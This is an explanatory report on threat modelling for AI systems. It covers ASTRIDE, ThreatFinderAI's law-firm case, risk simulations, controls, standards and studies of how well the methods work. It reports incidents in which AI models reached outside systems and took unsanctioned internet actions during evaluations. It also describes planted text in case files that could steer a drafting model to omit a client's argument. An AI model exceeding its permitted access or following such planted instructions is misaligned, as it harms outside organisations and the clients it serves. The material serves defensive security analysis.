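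VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* describes a later OWASP report that groups agents by what they do, how developers build them, how they interact and how much autonomy they have. The report also links the risks to incidents, security advisories and CVE numbers. This could help a team find cases involving agents like its own, which matters more than whether a risk is in the top ten.

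### ASTRIDE

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. It also automates much of the analyst's work. The analyst supplies a diagram, three models trained to read diagrams each propose threats, and a fourth model combines their answers into one list with suggested controls.

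The evidence that ASTRIDE identifies threats more accurately is thin. Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 automatically generated examples to train and test the diagram readers, setting aside about 200 for testing. They don't report how many threats the models found or missed in the test examples. Instead they show a few sample answers and training curves, which by their own account suggest overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). In one sample, a model named one threat before the extra training and three afterwards. That may be an improvement, but a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate, and STRIDE had already drawn complaints for producing too many threats. To support their conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification", they would need to compare the models' lists with lists that experts made independently.

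ASTRIDE also depends on a complete diagram, as STRIDE does, and three models reading the same picture may all miss the same threat.

### Two incidents as tests of scoping

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned internet actions across 10 of 122 runs. It is open to interpretation what a threat analysis should have recorded beforehand, but both cases are useful for testing where a team draws the boundary of its system.

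A map that listed only the people who build, use or are judged by a model would omit the three organisations. A team would find them by asking whose systems the model could reach. The team might well answer "nobody's, because the test environment is isolated", but that is an assumption and belongs in the record with its justification, as would an assumption about a model from an outside supplier.

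| Assumption | Who could lose if it is false | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment is isolated | Owners of any system the agent can reach | A check from inside the environment, repeated after each change of settings |
| The agent will use its access only for the task | The same owners, and the organisation running the test | Many runs with a record of every outside action |
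| Somebody will notice and stop a problem in time | The same people | A drill that measures how long this takes |

The second assumption matters most when an agent needs internet access to do its job, because the team can't then rely on isolation. The institute's figures show why a few clean trials are weak support for it. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of the runs. If a team made ten independent runs at that rate, it would see none with a probability of

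(112/122)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

The rate could be very different for another model or task, so a team shouldn't adopt the 8% as its own estimate. The affected runs averaged almost two unsanctioned actions each, so a team should record both how often runs go wrong and how many unsanctioned actions the agent takes before it stops.

None of the four methods leads an analyst directly to the isolation assumption. MAESTRO has an evaluation layer, but the threats in it are damage to the evaluation or leaks from it, such as biased benchmarks and exposed logs, not break-ins at outside organisations. OWASP's third question covers outside systems, but a team that trusted its isolation might consider only the tools inside. The "Rogue agents" entry in the Top 10 describes the behaviour but not who it could harm. The diagram given to ASTRIDE would show a sealed environment, with no arrow to the internet to examine.

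A simple remedy would be to draw the diagram twice, once with the isolation working and once without it. Anyone who appears only on the second diagram is a stakeholder who depends on the isolation, and the team should decide who will check that it works before each run.

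## How do the findings decide which controls to choose?

A register of threats and vulnerabilities usually contains more problems than an organisation can afford to fix. For each problem, the organisation can drop the feature that causes it, add a control, pass some of the loss to someone else (such as an insurer) or accept the risk.

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes ThreatFinderAI, a public web tool, and follows these decisions from start to finish in a case at a Swiss legal-advice firm. An advisor at the firm reads a client's case and often decides to send a letter of objection, which an assistant prepares by filling in a template with the details of the client and the case. The firm wondered whether a language model could write these letters instead.

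### ThreatFinderAI at the law firm

The tool takes its users through seven steps:

1. *Set the objective.* The user picks a key asset and a key security property. The firm chose client data and confidentiality. It considered integrity less critical because an advisor would check every letter, and availability less critical because staff could still write letters by hand.
2. *Draw the system.* An architect drew a diagram with the tool's symbols, which represent the assets in ENISA's inventory. It showed one cloud platform that held the client records, another that ran the language model, and a link to an outside service that supplied case files.
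3. *List the assets.* Each symbol has a label that software can read, so the tool compiled the list itself. It found ten assets.
4. *Look up threats.* The tool can search ENISA's threats, MITRE ATLAS or the OWASP AI Exchange. The architect had never used the AI Exchange but chose it because he knew OWASP's other work. With confidentiality as the goal, the tool displayed only four of the ten assets: client information, case files, the model's input and its output. The firm set the case files aside because they came from a third party, and examined client information. The tool suggested six threats.
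5. *Discard threats that don't apply.* The firm didn't plan to train a model on client data, so it excluded threats from the development stage. Three remained: client data could leak through the prompt, the output could contain sensitive text (such as copyrighted passages or client details), and someone could steal the client records. The firm already faced the third threat, since its records were already in the cloud, so it concentrated on the first two.
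6. *Look up controls.* The tool searched for controls that suited data assets and a model in use.
7. *Estimate the remaining risk.* The firm estimated what it might still lose with the controls in place, and the tool ran a simulation.

The sixth step produced three controls for each threat.

| Threat | Controls |
|---|---|
| Client data leaks through the prompt | Minimise or anonymise the data; restrict access to client information; encrypt the connection |
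| The output contains sensitive text | Detect and filter sensitive fields; monitor and keep outputs; review outputs by hand |

Von der Assen and colleagues used these findings to propose three changes to the design. Software would anonymise client data while writing the prompt, the system would log inputs and outputs, and someone would review each draft before using it as a letter. The firm considered all the controls feasible.

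The list needs further thought because the tool matches controls to a type of asset and a stage of the system's life, not to how a particular threat works. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading the prompt, but the company that runs the model can still read it. Of the three controls for the first threat, only minimising or anonymising the data reduces what that company receives. The logs would help the firm investigate a leak, but they would also create a second store of client details that someone could steal.

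The firm also set aside the risk of someone stealing its client records a little too quickly. The records would stay where they were, but new software would need access to them, and a thief could try to reach them through that software.

A simpler way to protect some of the data is to have the model return a draft with blanks, which ordinary software can then fill in with the client's name and address, so these details never need to enter the prompt. Other facts, such as a rare illness or a small employer, may still identify the client, so the firm would still need to anonymise the rest.

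### The same case with clients in view

The firm set integrity aside because an advisor would check the letters. That review is a control, and the firm relied on it before identifying what the advisor would need to catch.

Suppose the firm sends 2,000 letters a year and 3% of the model's drafts, or 60, contain a serious error. If the advisor catches 90% of them, six bad letters go out each year. If she gets used to good drafts and reads them faster, she might catch only 70%, and then 18 go out. These figures are invented, but the case for ignoring integrity depends on the real catch rate, which nobody had measured.

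Starting with stakeholders would have made this harder to miss.

| Stakeholder | What they could lose | Did the confidentiality goal cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Privacy | Yes |
| Client | The case, if the letter is wrong or late | No |
| Advisor | Her professional reputation, if she approves a bad letter | No |
| Other people named in the case files | Privacy | The tool displayed the files, but the firm set them aside |
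| Case-file service | Control over its copyrighted text | Yes, as sensitive text in the output |

The second row probably matters most to many clients, since they hired the firm to make a good objection. It also weakens the argument about availability. Objections usually have deadlines, so writing letters by hand is an adequate fallback only if enough people still have the time and skill to do it at short notice.

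The case files also need attention because their text goes into the prompt. Anyone who can get a document into a case file can attempt prompt injection. Von der Assen and colleagues don't describe who writes these documents, so the firm would need to find out. If the files include statements from the other side, an opponent could hide an instruction in one to leave out the client's best argument. The resulting letter might be fluent and contain nothing false. An advisor who could spot a false sentence by reading the letter would have to know the file to notice the missing argument.

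The firm can't rely on the model to ignore such lines, but it can limit the consequences, as David C recommends. The model should have no tools and no ability to send anything. The advisor could also list the file's main arguments before she sees the draft, then check that the draft includes each one, which would catch ordinary omissions too.

A second example has the same narrow objective. In *ThreatFinderAI*, von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a fictitious company that wants a language model to answer customers' questions. They again choose data and confidentiality, and the main threat they select is a leak through the prompt. But the prompt also includes material from customer forums, where strangers can presumably post anything. The tool lets users choose integrity and browse the full list of threats, so integrity was left out mainly because of how people use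 the first step.

### Checking the loss simulation

The law firm identified two risks that would remain with the controls in place. The anonymising software could fail, which might lead to fines and to clients leaving. The advisor could also overlook copyrighted text, which might lead to a legal dispute. For each of these three outcomes, the firm estimated a range for how many times it might happen in ten years and a range for how much each event would cost, along with how confident it was in these ranges.

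ThreatFinderAI turns the estimates into two probability distributions. It uses a Poisson distribution for the number of events, which gives the probability of *k* events as

e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!,

where λ is the average number. It uses a log-normal distribution for the cost of an event, meaning that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. Most costs are then moderate and a few are very large. The tool draws values from both distributions 100,000 times to build up a range of possible losses, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The "expected" loss it reports is the middle result, which half of the runs exceed. A fifth of the runs fall below the "optimistic" figure, and a fifth exceed the "pessimistic" one.

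The results are easy to check roughly by hand. For clients leaving, the firm gave a range of CHF 100,000 to CHF 500,000 per event with 90% confidence. On the usual reading, 5% of costs fall below this range and 5% above it. The log-normal distribution then has

μ = (ln 100,000 + ln 500,000) / 2 ≈ 12.32

σ = (ln 500,000 − ln 100,000) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.49

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) ≈ CHF 252,000.

The firm expected between zero and five such events in ten years. Five events at the mean cost come to CHF 1.26 million, but the published expected loss is CHF 1,822,151. That would take more than seven average events. The other two outcomes show the same pattern. (The legal dispute has 95% confidence, so 1.96 replaces 1.645.)

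| Outcome | Events in ten years | Cost per event (CHF) | Mean cost | Most events × mean cost | Published expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0 to 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 40,400 | 80,800 | 139,647 |
| Clients leaving | 0 to 5 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 252,000 | 1,260,000 | 1,822,151 |
| Legal dispute | 0 to 1 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 246,000 | 246,000 | 292,027 |

A more typical number of events widens the gap. If λ is 2.5, the middle of the firm's range, the chance of more than five events is about 4%, which fits the firm's estimate reasonably well. The average loss is then 2.5 × 252,000 = CHF 630,000, roughly a third of the published figure.

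The ranges aren't strict limits, so some runs should exceed them, but not this many. For the legal dispute, 95% confidence in "0 to 1" means the chance of two or more disputes is at most 5%. A single dispute costs more than CHF 292,027 about 4.5% of the time. The total cost should therefore exceed that figure in at most about 9% of runs, but in the published result it does so in half of them.

The stated inputs therefore don't reproduce the published figures. The period the figures cover is also unclear, because the paper describes the results as annualised but the number of events covers ten years. If the results are annual, the discrepancy is about ten times larger.

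Clients leaving still ranks first after the recalculation, followed by the legal dispute and then the fine. A firm could still use this order to decide where to look first, but it shouldn't base a budget on the amounts. A control that prevented most client departures for CHF 1 million over ten years would look worthwhile against a loss of CHF 1.8 million, but not against one of CHF 630,000.

Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove the estimates correct, because there is so little data on AI risks. They see the simulation as a way to discuss strategic risk. They suggest that the firm could let clients choose between a cheaper, partly automated service and a more expensive one done entirely by experts. Fewer clients might then leave after a leak, because they would have known about the technology. But the leak would do just as much harm to the clients who chose the cheaper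 service.

### What is a control worth?

The simulation covers only the losses that remain after the controls, so it doesn't measure how much risk any one control removes. The firm would need to run it twice, with and without the control, and compare the difference in losses with the control's price.

Suppose the anonymising software costs CHF 20,000 a year, or CHF 200,000 over ten years. The firm expects one costly leak in ten years without it and half a leak, on average, with it. If a leak costs the firm CHF 252,000, the software saves CHF 126,000 over the ten years, which is less than it costs, so it isn't worth buying.

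But as with the travel company's filter, the answer depends on whose losses count. All three outcomes in the case are losses to the firm, including "customer losses", which means losing customers. If a leak also caused clients CHF 200,000 of harm, the software would prevent CHF 226,000 of harm and be worth its price.

### Simpler scoring

A small firm rarely has good enough estimates to justify a simulation. It can rate each problem with words instead, as long as it defines them. For likelihood, *rare* could mean less than once in ten years, *frequent* more than once a year, and *occasional* anything in between. For harm to the worst-affected stakeholder, *minor* could mean somebody can fix it within days, *serious* that people lose money or trust but can recover, and *severe* that nobody can undo it. Before the firm rates anything, it agrees on what to do for each combination of likelihood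 and harm.

| Likelihood | Minor harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Fix when convenient | Fix before launch | Fix before launch |
| Occasional | Accept | Fix by an agreed date | Fix before launch |
| Rare | Accept | Accept, with a named owner | The directors decide |

This avoids FMEA's problem with multiplied scores. When nobody knows how likely a problem is, it is also useful to treat it as frequent until there is some evidence.

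On the invented figures above, six bad letters a year would still go out after a careful review. A lost case often can't be undone, so the problem stays "frequent" and "severe", and the firm should add another control before launch. Planted text in a case file also counts as frequent for now, because the firm doesn't know who can add documents. It might learn within a week that only courts can, and could then lower the rating.

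The firm can't use the table to add risks together or to decide whether one severe problem justifies more spending than another. It would still need numerical estimates to make an expensive choice between two controls.

### Tracing each control to a threat

The firm should record what each control is for. The table below does this for the law firm, with tests it could run.

| Control | Threat it addresses | What it doesn't stop | Test |
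|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymise the prompt | The model's provider receives client details | Unusual facts that identify a client | Run old cases and count the details it misses |
| Encrypt the connection | An outsider reads the prompt on its way | The provider reading it | Check the connection's settings |
| Filter the output | Client details or copyrighted text in a letter | Close paraphrases | Plant known passages and count the misses |
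| Advisor lists the arguments first | The draft omits one, by accident or because of planted text | Arguments that she missed too | Slip altered drafts into her normal work |
| Log inputs and outputs | Nobody can find the cause of a leak | The leak itself | Try to trace a staged leak |

The table helps the firm find missing controls and controls it may not need. If a threat is in the register but not in the table, it has no control, so somebody should either add one or sign a statement accepting the risk. A control with no threat listed beside it may be a waste of money, or it may protect against a threat that nobody wrote down. The firm should find out which before removing it.

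A clean test result is limited evidence, as with the lender's 50 refusals. Anonymising software that misses a detail in 1.5% of cases would have about a one in twenty chance of passing a test on 200 old cases without a miss. At 2,000 letters a year, it would expose 30 clients. A firm that has promised clients anonymity should probably test more than 200 cases.

Published tables can save some of the work of matching vulnerabilities to controls. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* maps 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. A company that has to satisfy several frameworks can use it to find where their requirements are similar. The company still has to determine which of the 51 vulnerabilities its own system has, and whether a control works on that system.

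In a larger organisation, the register also has to reach the people who can approve spending. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for NIST, recommends feeding registers of technology risks into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. Directors will need a shorter version, but an entry such as "AI: medium risk" is too vague to support a decision. Each line in the summary should name the loss and who would suffer it, and refer back to the full entry.

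### When should the team repeat the analysis?

The law firm left several items out of its analysis, each for a reason that was true at the time. If one of those reasons stops being true, that is a good time to reconsider the item.

| Left out | Reason | Change that should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to integrity | An advisor checks every letter | The firm checks only a sample, or lets the system send letters |
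| Threats to availability | Staff can write letters by hand | The assistants leave or lose practice |
| Threats during development | Nobody trains a model on client data | The firm adapts a model to its old letters, or the provider changes its terms |
| Theft of client records | The firm already faced this risk | New software gets access to the records |
| Case files | They come from a third party | The service accepts documents from new sources |

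By these rules the firm should reopen the fourth row at once, because the project itself gives new software access to the records.

The team should at least repeat the tests when the model version changes, even if the diagram stays the same. It should do the same after a near miss, an incident, or the publication of an attack whose requirements match the adversary footprint. After an incident, it should repeat the tests before switching the system back on. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes similar advice from three US agencies to developers of the most advanced models, including that they confirm containment before agents resume work.

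NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that applies Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI, and presents it as support for continually monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. On this view, an analysis is never finished. A small firm can't have an analyst monitoring constantly, so it should set a date for the next full review, perhaps a year away, and use the triggers until then.

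### Should baseline controls come first?

Some security specialists would install a standard set of controls first and analyse the system afterwards. This approach has considerable merit, because attacks can happen before the analysis is finished, and separate user accounts, backups and prompt software updates are worthwhile in almost any system. Von der Assen and colleagues themselves mention the scarcity of cybersecurity talent, and a firm with no analyst can still follow a checklist.

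A standard list can also contain threats that a local analysis misses. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a European standard for AI. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the standard addresses risks including indirect prompt injection, which the law firm's confidentiality goal left out. On that threat, a firm working through the standard might have done better than one using ThreatFinderAI.

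A baseline, however, contains somebody else's analysis of a typical system. Its writers can foresee prompt injection, but they can't know that a client of this firm will lose her case if a letter arrives a day late. NIST accepts that a general list needs adapting. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as sets of controls made by tailoring a baseline. NIST plans separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and developers. It intends organisations to use them alongside their own risk management and take as many or as few suggestions as apply. The overlays are also unfinished. In January 2026, NIST was still circulating an annotated outline of the one for predictive AI (NIST, 2026).

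A baseline control can also do harm, as the law firm's logs could.

The disagreement mostly disappears if the firm sorts controls by cost and by how easily it can reverse them. On the first day it could give each user a separate account, turn off functions such as web search and image processing, and test the system only with invented clients. These steps are cheap and send no data anywhere new. The firm should wait for the analysis before buying a filter, building anonymising software or telling clients that the system is safe. It should also list the early controls in the tracing table with "baseline" in place of a threat, and replace that word once it knows what each control does for this system.

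### What laws and standards require

Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes much of this process a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it requires them to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to estimate those risks for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must then adopt measures to address those risks, continue the process throughout the system's life, and take account of what they learn after launch.

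The article also sets an order for choosing measures. A provider should first remove or reduce risks through the design, as far as that is technically feasible. It should then control the risks it can't remove, and give users the information and training they need. Filling in clients' names after the model has finished is a design measure, while warning advisors to read drafts carefully is information for users. The provider must also judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

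An analysis like the law firm's would not satisfy Article 9 because its objective was confidentiality and all three of its losses were losses to the firm. But the duty probably wouldn't apply to the firm, since the Act's high-risk category covers certain systems for courts but not systems for a private firm's letters to the other side. It would probably apply to the recruitment firm that sells CV screening.

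Neither has to comply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

ETSI's EN 304 223 is already in force as a standard, but following it is voluntary unless a customer's contract requires it. AI News reports that it requires threat modelling during the design phase, covering attacks specific to AI such as membership inference. Developers also have to restrict functions that the system doesn't need. If a system only processes text but its model can also handle images and audio, they have to manage the unused abilities as a risk. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the catalogue entry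 from the Estonian standards body EVS, doesn't link the standard to any EU directive or regulation, so following the standard may not satisfy the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI as a whole, and auditors can certify organisations against it. It is a sensible compromise between baselines and analysis. The organisation assesses its risks and chooses controls, then checks them against a reference list in the standard in case it has overlooked any. It has to give reasons for the controls it includes and for those on the list that it leaves out. If the law firm had followed this process, it would have had to explain in writing why it needed no control for a wrong letter.

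In the United States, NIST is writing a voluntary guide to help organisations decide which cybersecurity outcomes matter most for AI. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025), covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile sets priorities within NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework and doesn't replace it.

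The project is now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so the new name doesn't mean the guide covers only more powerful systems. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) was published as a final document in August 2026, but as of November 2026 NIST was still reviewing comments on the profile itself and planned to publish another draft for public comment before the final version.

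## How well do these methods work?

A company can do every analysis a standard requires and still miss the most important problems. Judging how well a method works requires comparing its findings with everything that could go wrong with the system, and nobody has a complete list of that.

Researchers usually measure two things:

precision = real threats reported / all threats reported

recall = real threats reported / all real threats

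A study that measures only recall can rank a method first even when most of the threats it reports aren't real. Suppose a system has 50 real threats. A team reports 40 threats, of which 30 are real, so its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A program reports 400, of which 45 are real, so its recall is 90% but its precision is only about 11%. Checking all 400 at five minutes each would take about 33 hours.

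A good method should also give similar results when different teams use it, and it should lead them to choose better controls. Researchers have measured these two qualities less often.

### The problem of completeness

Precision is easier to measure than recall because experts can check each reported threat. Measuring recall requires a full list of real threats, so researchers have to use a substitute for that list.

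The usual substitute is a list made by experts. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, point out that experts may disagree, work at different levels of detail or miss threats. An incomplete list can make a method look worse than it is. Suppose the experts list 40 threats, and a tool finds 30 of them plus 20 others. The tool's precision is 60% if all 20 count as mistakes, but 80% if ten of them are real threats. In *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, language models proposed plausible threats that were missing from a list of 745 known ones.

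Researchers can instead count the entries in a published catalogue that apply to the system. This gives a clear total, but the resulting score measures how thoroughly a team worked through the catalogue, and it doesn't fall when the team misses a threat that the catalogue omits. Adamov and colleagues used a third substitute, software whose makers had deliberately filled it with security flaws for training purposes. Those flaws certainly exist, although they may be more typical than the flaws in a real product.

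The level of detail affects all these counts, so an analyst who lists more threats hasn't necessarily found more. One analyst may write "someone steals client records", while another lists theft by an employee, a supplier and an intruder as three threats.

A team without an answer key can estimate what it has missed by having two groups search separately. If one group finds *a* threats, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

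*N* ≈ *ab* / *m*.

If one group finds 30 threats, another finds 25, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 25 ÷ 15, or 50. Together the groups have found 40 different threats, so about ten remain to be found. Ecologists use this formula to estimate the size of animal populations.

The formula assumes that the groups search independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. If both groups used the same catalogue, they might have 24 threats in common. The estimate would then be about 31, the number they had already found, and the team might wrongly conclude that it had missed nothing. The two groups should therefore use different methods or have different backgrounds. Even then, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

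### ThreatFinderAI's user experiment

Von der Assen and colleagues tested ThreatFinderAI, the tool in the law-firm case, on a clinical data platform that was still in development. The platform would collect and share patients' data, anonymise it, and let researchers train models on it.

Four experts, two in conventional cybersecurity, one in AI security and one in data science, first analysed the platform by hand. They drew a diagram of the system, gathered possible threats from industry reports and research papers, and examined ten areas of concern. They identified 44 threats, all of which were among the 96 in the tool's catalogue.

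Seven other people, who reported no knowledge of cybersecurity, then watched a video about the tool, received a description of the platform and built their own threat models. The experts judged these threat models, and the participants rated the tool on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100.

| Participant's degree | Knowledge of AI | Usability score | Found every relevant threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
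| Master's, data science | Practical | 55 | Yes |
| Master's, data science | Practical | 70 | Yes |
| Bachelor's, software systems | Theoretical | 85 | Yes |
| Bachelor's, software systems | Theoretical | 52.5 | No |
| Bachelor's, information systems | Little or none | 52.5 | No |
| Master's, pharmacy | Little or none | 75 | Yes |
| Master's, law | Little or none | 45 | No |

Four of the seven participants found every relevant threat. The pharmacist's success is the most surprising, because they had struggled to identify the assets. The mean usability score was 62, which von der Assen and colleagues consider acceptable. The four who found every threat gave the tool an average score of 71, and the other three averaged 50. Participants may have done better because they found the tool easy to use, or rated it higher because they were doing well.

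This is encouraging for people with no security training, but the result is partly due to the catalogue. It contained all 44 of the experts' threats, so anyone who drew the right assets and accepted every suggestion would have found them all. If the other 52 threats in the catalogue were irrelevant to the platform, accepting all 96 would have given 100% recall and 46% precision. Von der Assen and colleagues note that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but they don't report how many each participant kept.

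The study also had no comparison group. Seven similar people with only a printed copy of the catalogue might have done as well, which would mean the diagrams and automatic searches added little. The judges had written the expert list themselves, so they may have been slow to recognise real threats missing from it.

Four of the seven participants succeeded, but with so few people the success rate is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 90%). Von der Assen and colleagues suggest that knowledge of AI was an advantage, since both people with practical experience succeeded. But if experience made no difference, both would still be among the four successes 29% of the time (4/7 × 3/6).

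The paper's summary claims more than the results support. It says that participants "effectively identified all potential threats", although three of the seven didn't find even the relevant ones. Elsewhere, the paper more cautiously recommends the tool to people with a technical background as guidance for a first pass, with further analysis to follow. The results are fairly consistent with that use.

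### Experiments on STRIDE

Researchers have tested STRIDE, the list of six threat types, with larger groups. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), 57 master's students analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. The study ran for three years, and only the version of the system used in the third year had security controls, which governed who could log in and what each user could do.

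In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) divided 110 master's students into 27 teams to analyse a home monitoring system. Some teams examined each part of the system's diagram separately, and the others examined pairs of parts that exchange data.

| System and version of STRIDE | Teams | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper system without controls | 10 | 81% | 36% |
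| Newspaper system with some controls | 4 | 76% | 31% |
| Home monitoring, part by part | 14 | 60% | 62% |
| Home monitoring, pair by pair | 13 | 60% | 49% |

The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. Scandariato and colleagues measured recall against the threats in STRIDE's catalogue that applied to the newspaper system. Tuma and Scandariato built a separate answer key for each team's diagram, and counted a threat as correct only if the students had put it in the right place and category. A real attack listed under the wrong category would therefore have lowered the team's precision.

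Teams missed many threats in both studies. On the newspaper system, they overlooked about two-thirds of the threats on average, even though they had the catalogue. The students seemed overwhelmed by the number of possible threats. They also seemed unaware of how many they had missed, so a team's confidence in its list is poor evidence that the list is complete.

Results varied widely around these averages. In the first two years, one team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Both teams had the same training, but they chose different parts of the system to analyse. Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more threats. This suggests that a company hiring one small team to use STRIDE can't tell from the method alone how thorough the result will be.

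In the home monitoring study, the part-by-part version had higher recall, and the difference was statistically significant. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students. It found no significant difference in precision or in the number of correct threats per hour, though this time the pair-by-pair teams did slightly better. The replication didn't measure recall, so the one clear difference in the original study remains unconfirmed.

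The newspaper study also offers some evidence on controls. In the third year, four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first they all neglected how the system would check users' identities, even though the instructions asked them to cover it. After the analysis, they specified hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and ways for customers to check that the website was genuine. STRIDE probably helped, but the students had also spent more time on the system by then, and no comparison team spent the same time without STRIDE. Scandariato and colleagues treat these observations as preliminary.

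### Do professionals do better?

Results from students may not apply well to experienced analysts. Mbaka and Tuma cite work in which 25 practitioners using a different method were very accurate, as experts had been in other studies. Professionals may also know their own systems better than students know a system from a course. However, the students in the newspaper study had more training than many professionals. Scandariato and colleagues quote a report from Microsoft that most Microsoft practitioners had at most two hours of threat modelling training.

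*Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in industry that tested whether a method finds the most important threats, which the student experiments did not test. The experiment compared STRIDE with an extended version called eSTRIDE. Teams found the same number of threats in a given time with either method, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats.

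Only eSTRIDE includes an analysis of assets, so the result fits the argument for listing assets before threats. But analysts using eSTRIDE also add information to the diagram and follow whole scenarios instead of examining one part at a time. Either change could explain the difference. Tuma and colleagues studied 15 participants in two automotive organisations, with one team per method in each. With only four teams, one unusually good analyst could have had a large effect.

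Many large companies do some analysis of this kind. Scandariato and colleagues cite a survey of 51 well-known firms with security programmes, of which 35 reviewed their designs for risks. Those firms had already invested in security, so the proportion among all companies is probably lower. Interviews summarised by Mbaka and Tuma suggest why some companies don't do it. People in organisations that develop software in short cycles valued STRIDE but found that it took a lot of manual work, that developers lacked the expertise, and that systematic analysis fitted badly into their way of working.

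The final report also has to be useful to the people who will fix the problems, and a tool with good recall can still produce a list that nobody knows how to use. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka observe that earlier research on threat modelling tools concentrated on the tools' features rather than their reports. They interviewed 15 people, mainly software engineers and security experts, about which parts of such reports they could act on.

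### Threat models written by language models

A language model can list threats in minutes from a diagram or a written description. ASTRIDE does this for AI agents, but Bandara and colleagues had little evidence for their claims about it. Other researchers have tested similar tools more thoroughly.

Adamov and colleagues built ThreMoLIA, which they tested with OpenAI's GPT-5, and compared it with Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which generates threats from fixed rules. They used two deliberately vulnerable applications, a cloud system with 7 known flaws and a banking application with 63. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one generated threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

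ThreMoLIA covered all seven flaws in the cloud system, and Microsoft's tool covered four. The results for the bank were as follows.

| Tool and information | Flaws covered, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool, diagram | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, with some documentation | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, the last two results combined | 58 |

Ten of the bank's flaws were in an AI system for customer support. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, while ThreMoLIA's best results included them all. ThreMoLIA also found 48 of the 53 ordinary flaws, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool.

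ThreMoLIA covered 65 of 70 flaws (93%), while Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). This comparison somewhat favours ThreMoLIA, because its best result for the bank used extra documents and combined two sets of output. With only the diagrams, it covered 53 of 70 (76%), still clearly more than Microsoft's tool. GPT-5 might also have seen both applications in its training data, since they are public. Adamov and colleagues changed the applications' names to reduce this risk, but the model might still recognise a familiar design.

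The more serious gap is that Adamov and colleagues didn't count irrelevant threats, though they acknowledge that a tool can have high recall and still generate them. They argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, and that the number of valid threats has no upper limit. ThreMoLIA has a language model check the output and remove invented threats, but a team still has to read whatever is left, and the paper doesn't report how long the lists were.

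The bank results also test the formula for estimating missed threats. If the combined result merged the two lists, then 54 + 52 − 58 = 48 flaws were on both. The formula estimates 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5 flaws in total, so a team without the answer key would have concluded that it had found practically everything, when it had missed five. Two runs of the same model tend to miss the same things, so a second run cannot replace a person with different knowledge.

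#### Comparisons with human analysts

Language models have done less well when their threat models are compared with people's. In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with lists from novices and experts. The threat models covered two applications that identify people by their physical characteristics. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts had identified.

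This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for ThreMoLIA. A flaw planted for training is usually a well-known type, whereas an expert may notice something specific to the system. The comparison also used software that matched threats by similar wording, so it may have missed pairs that described the same attack differently. Different language models could also explain part of the gap, since Mollaeefar and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered about as much as the way the tool prompted it.

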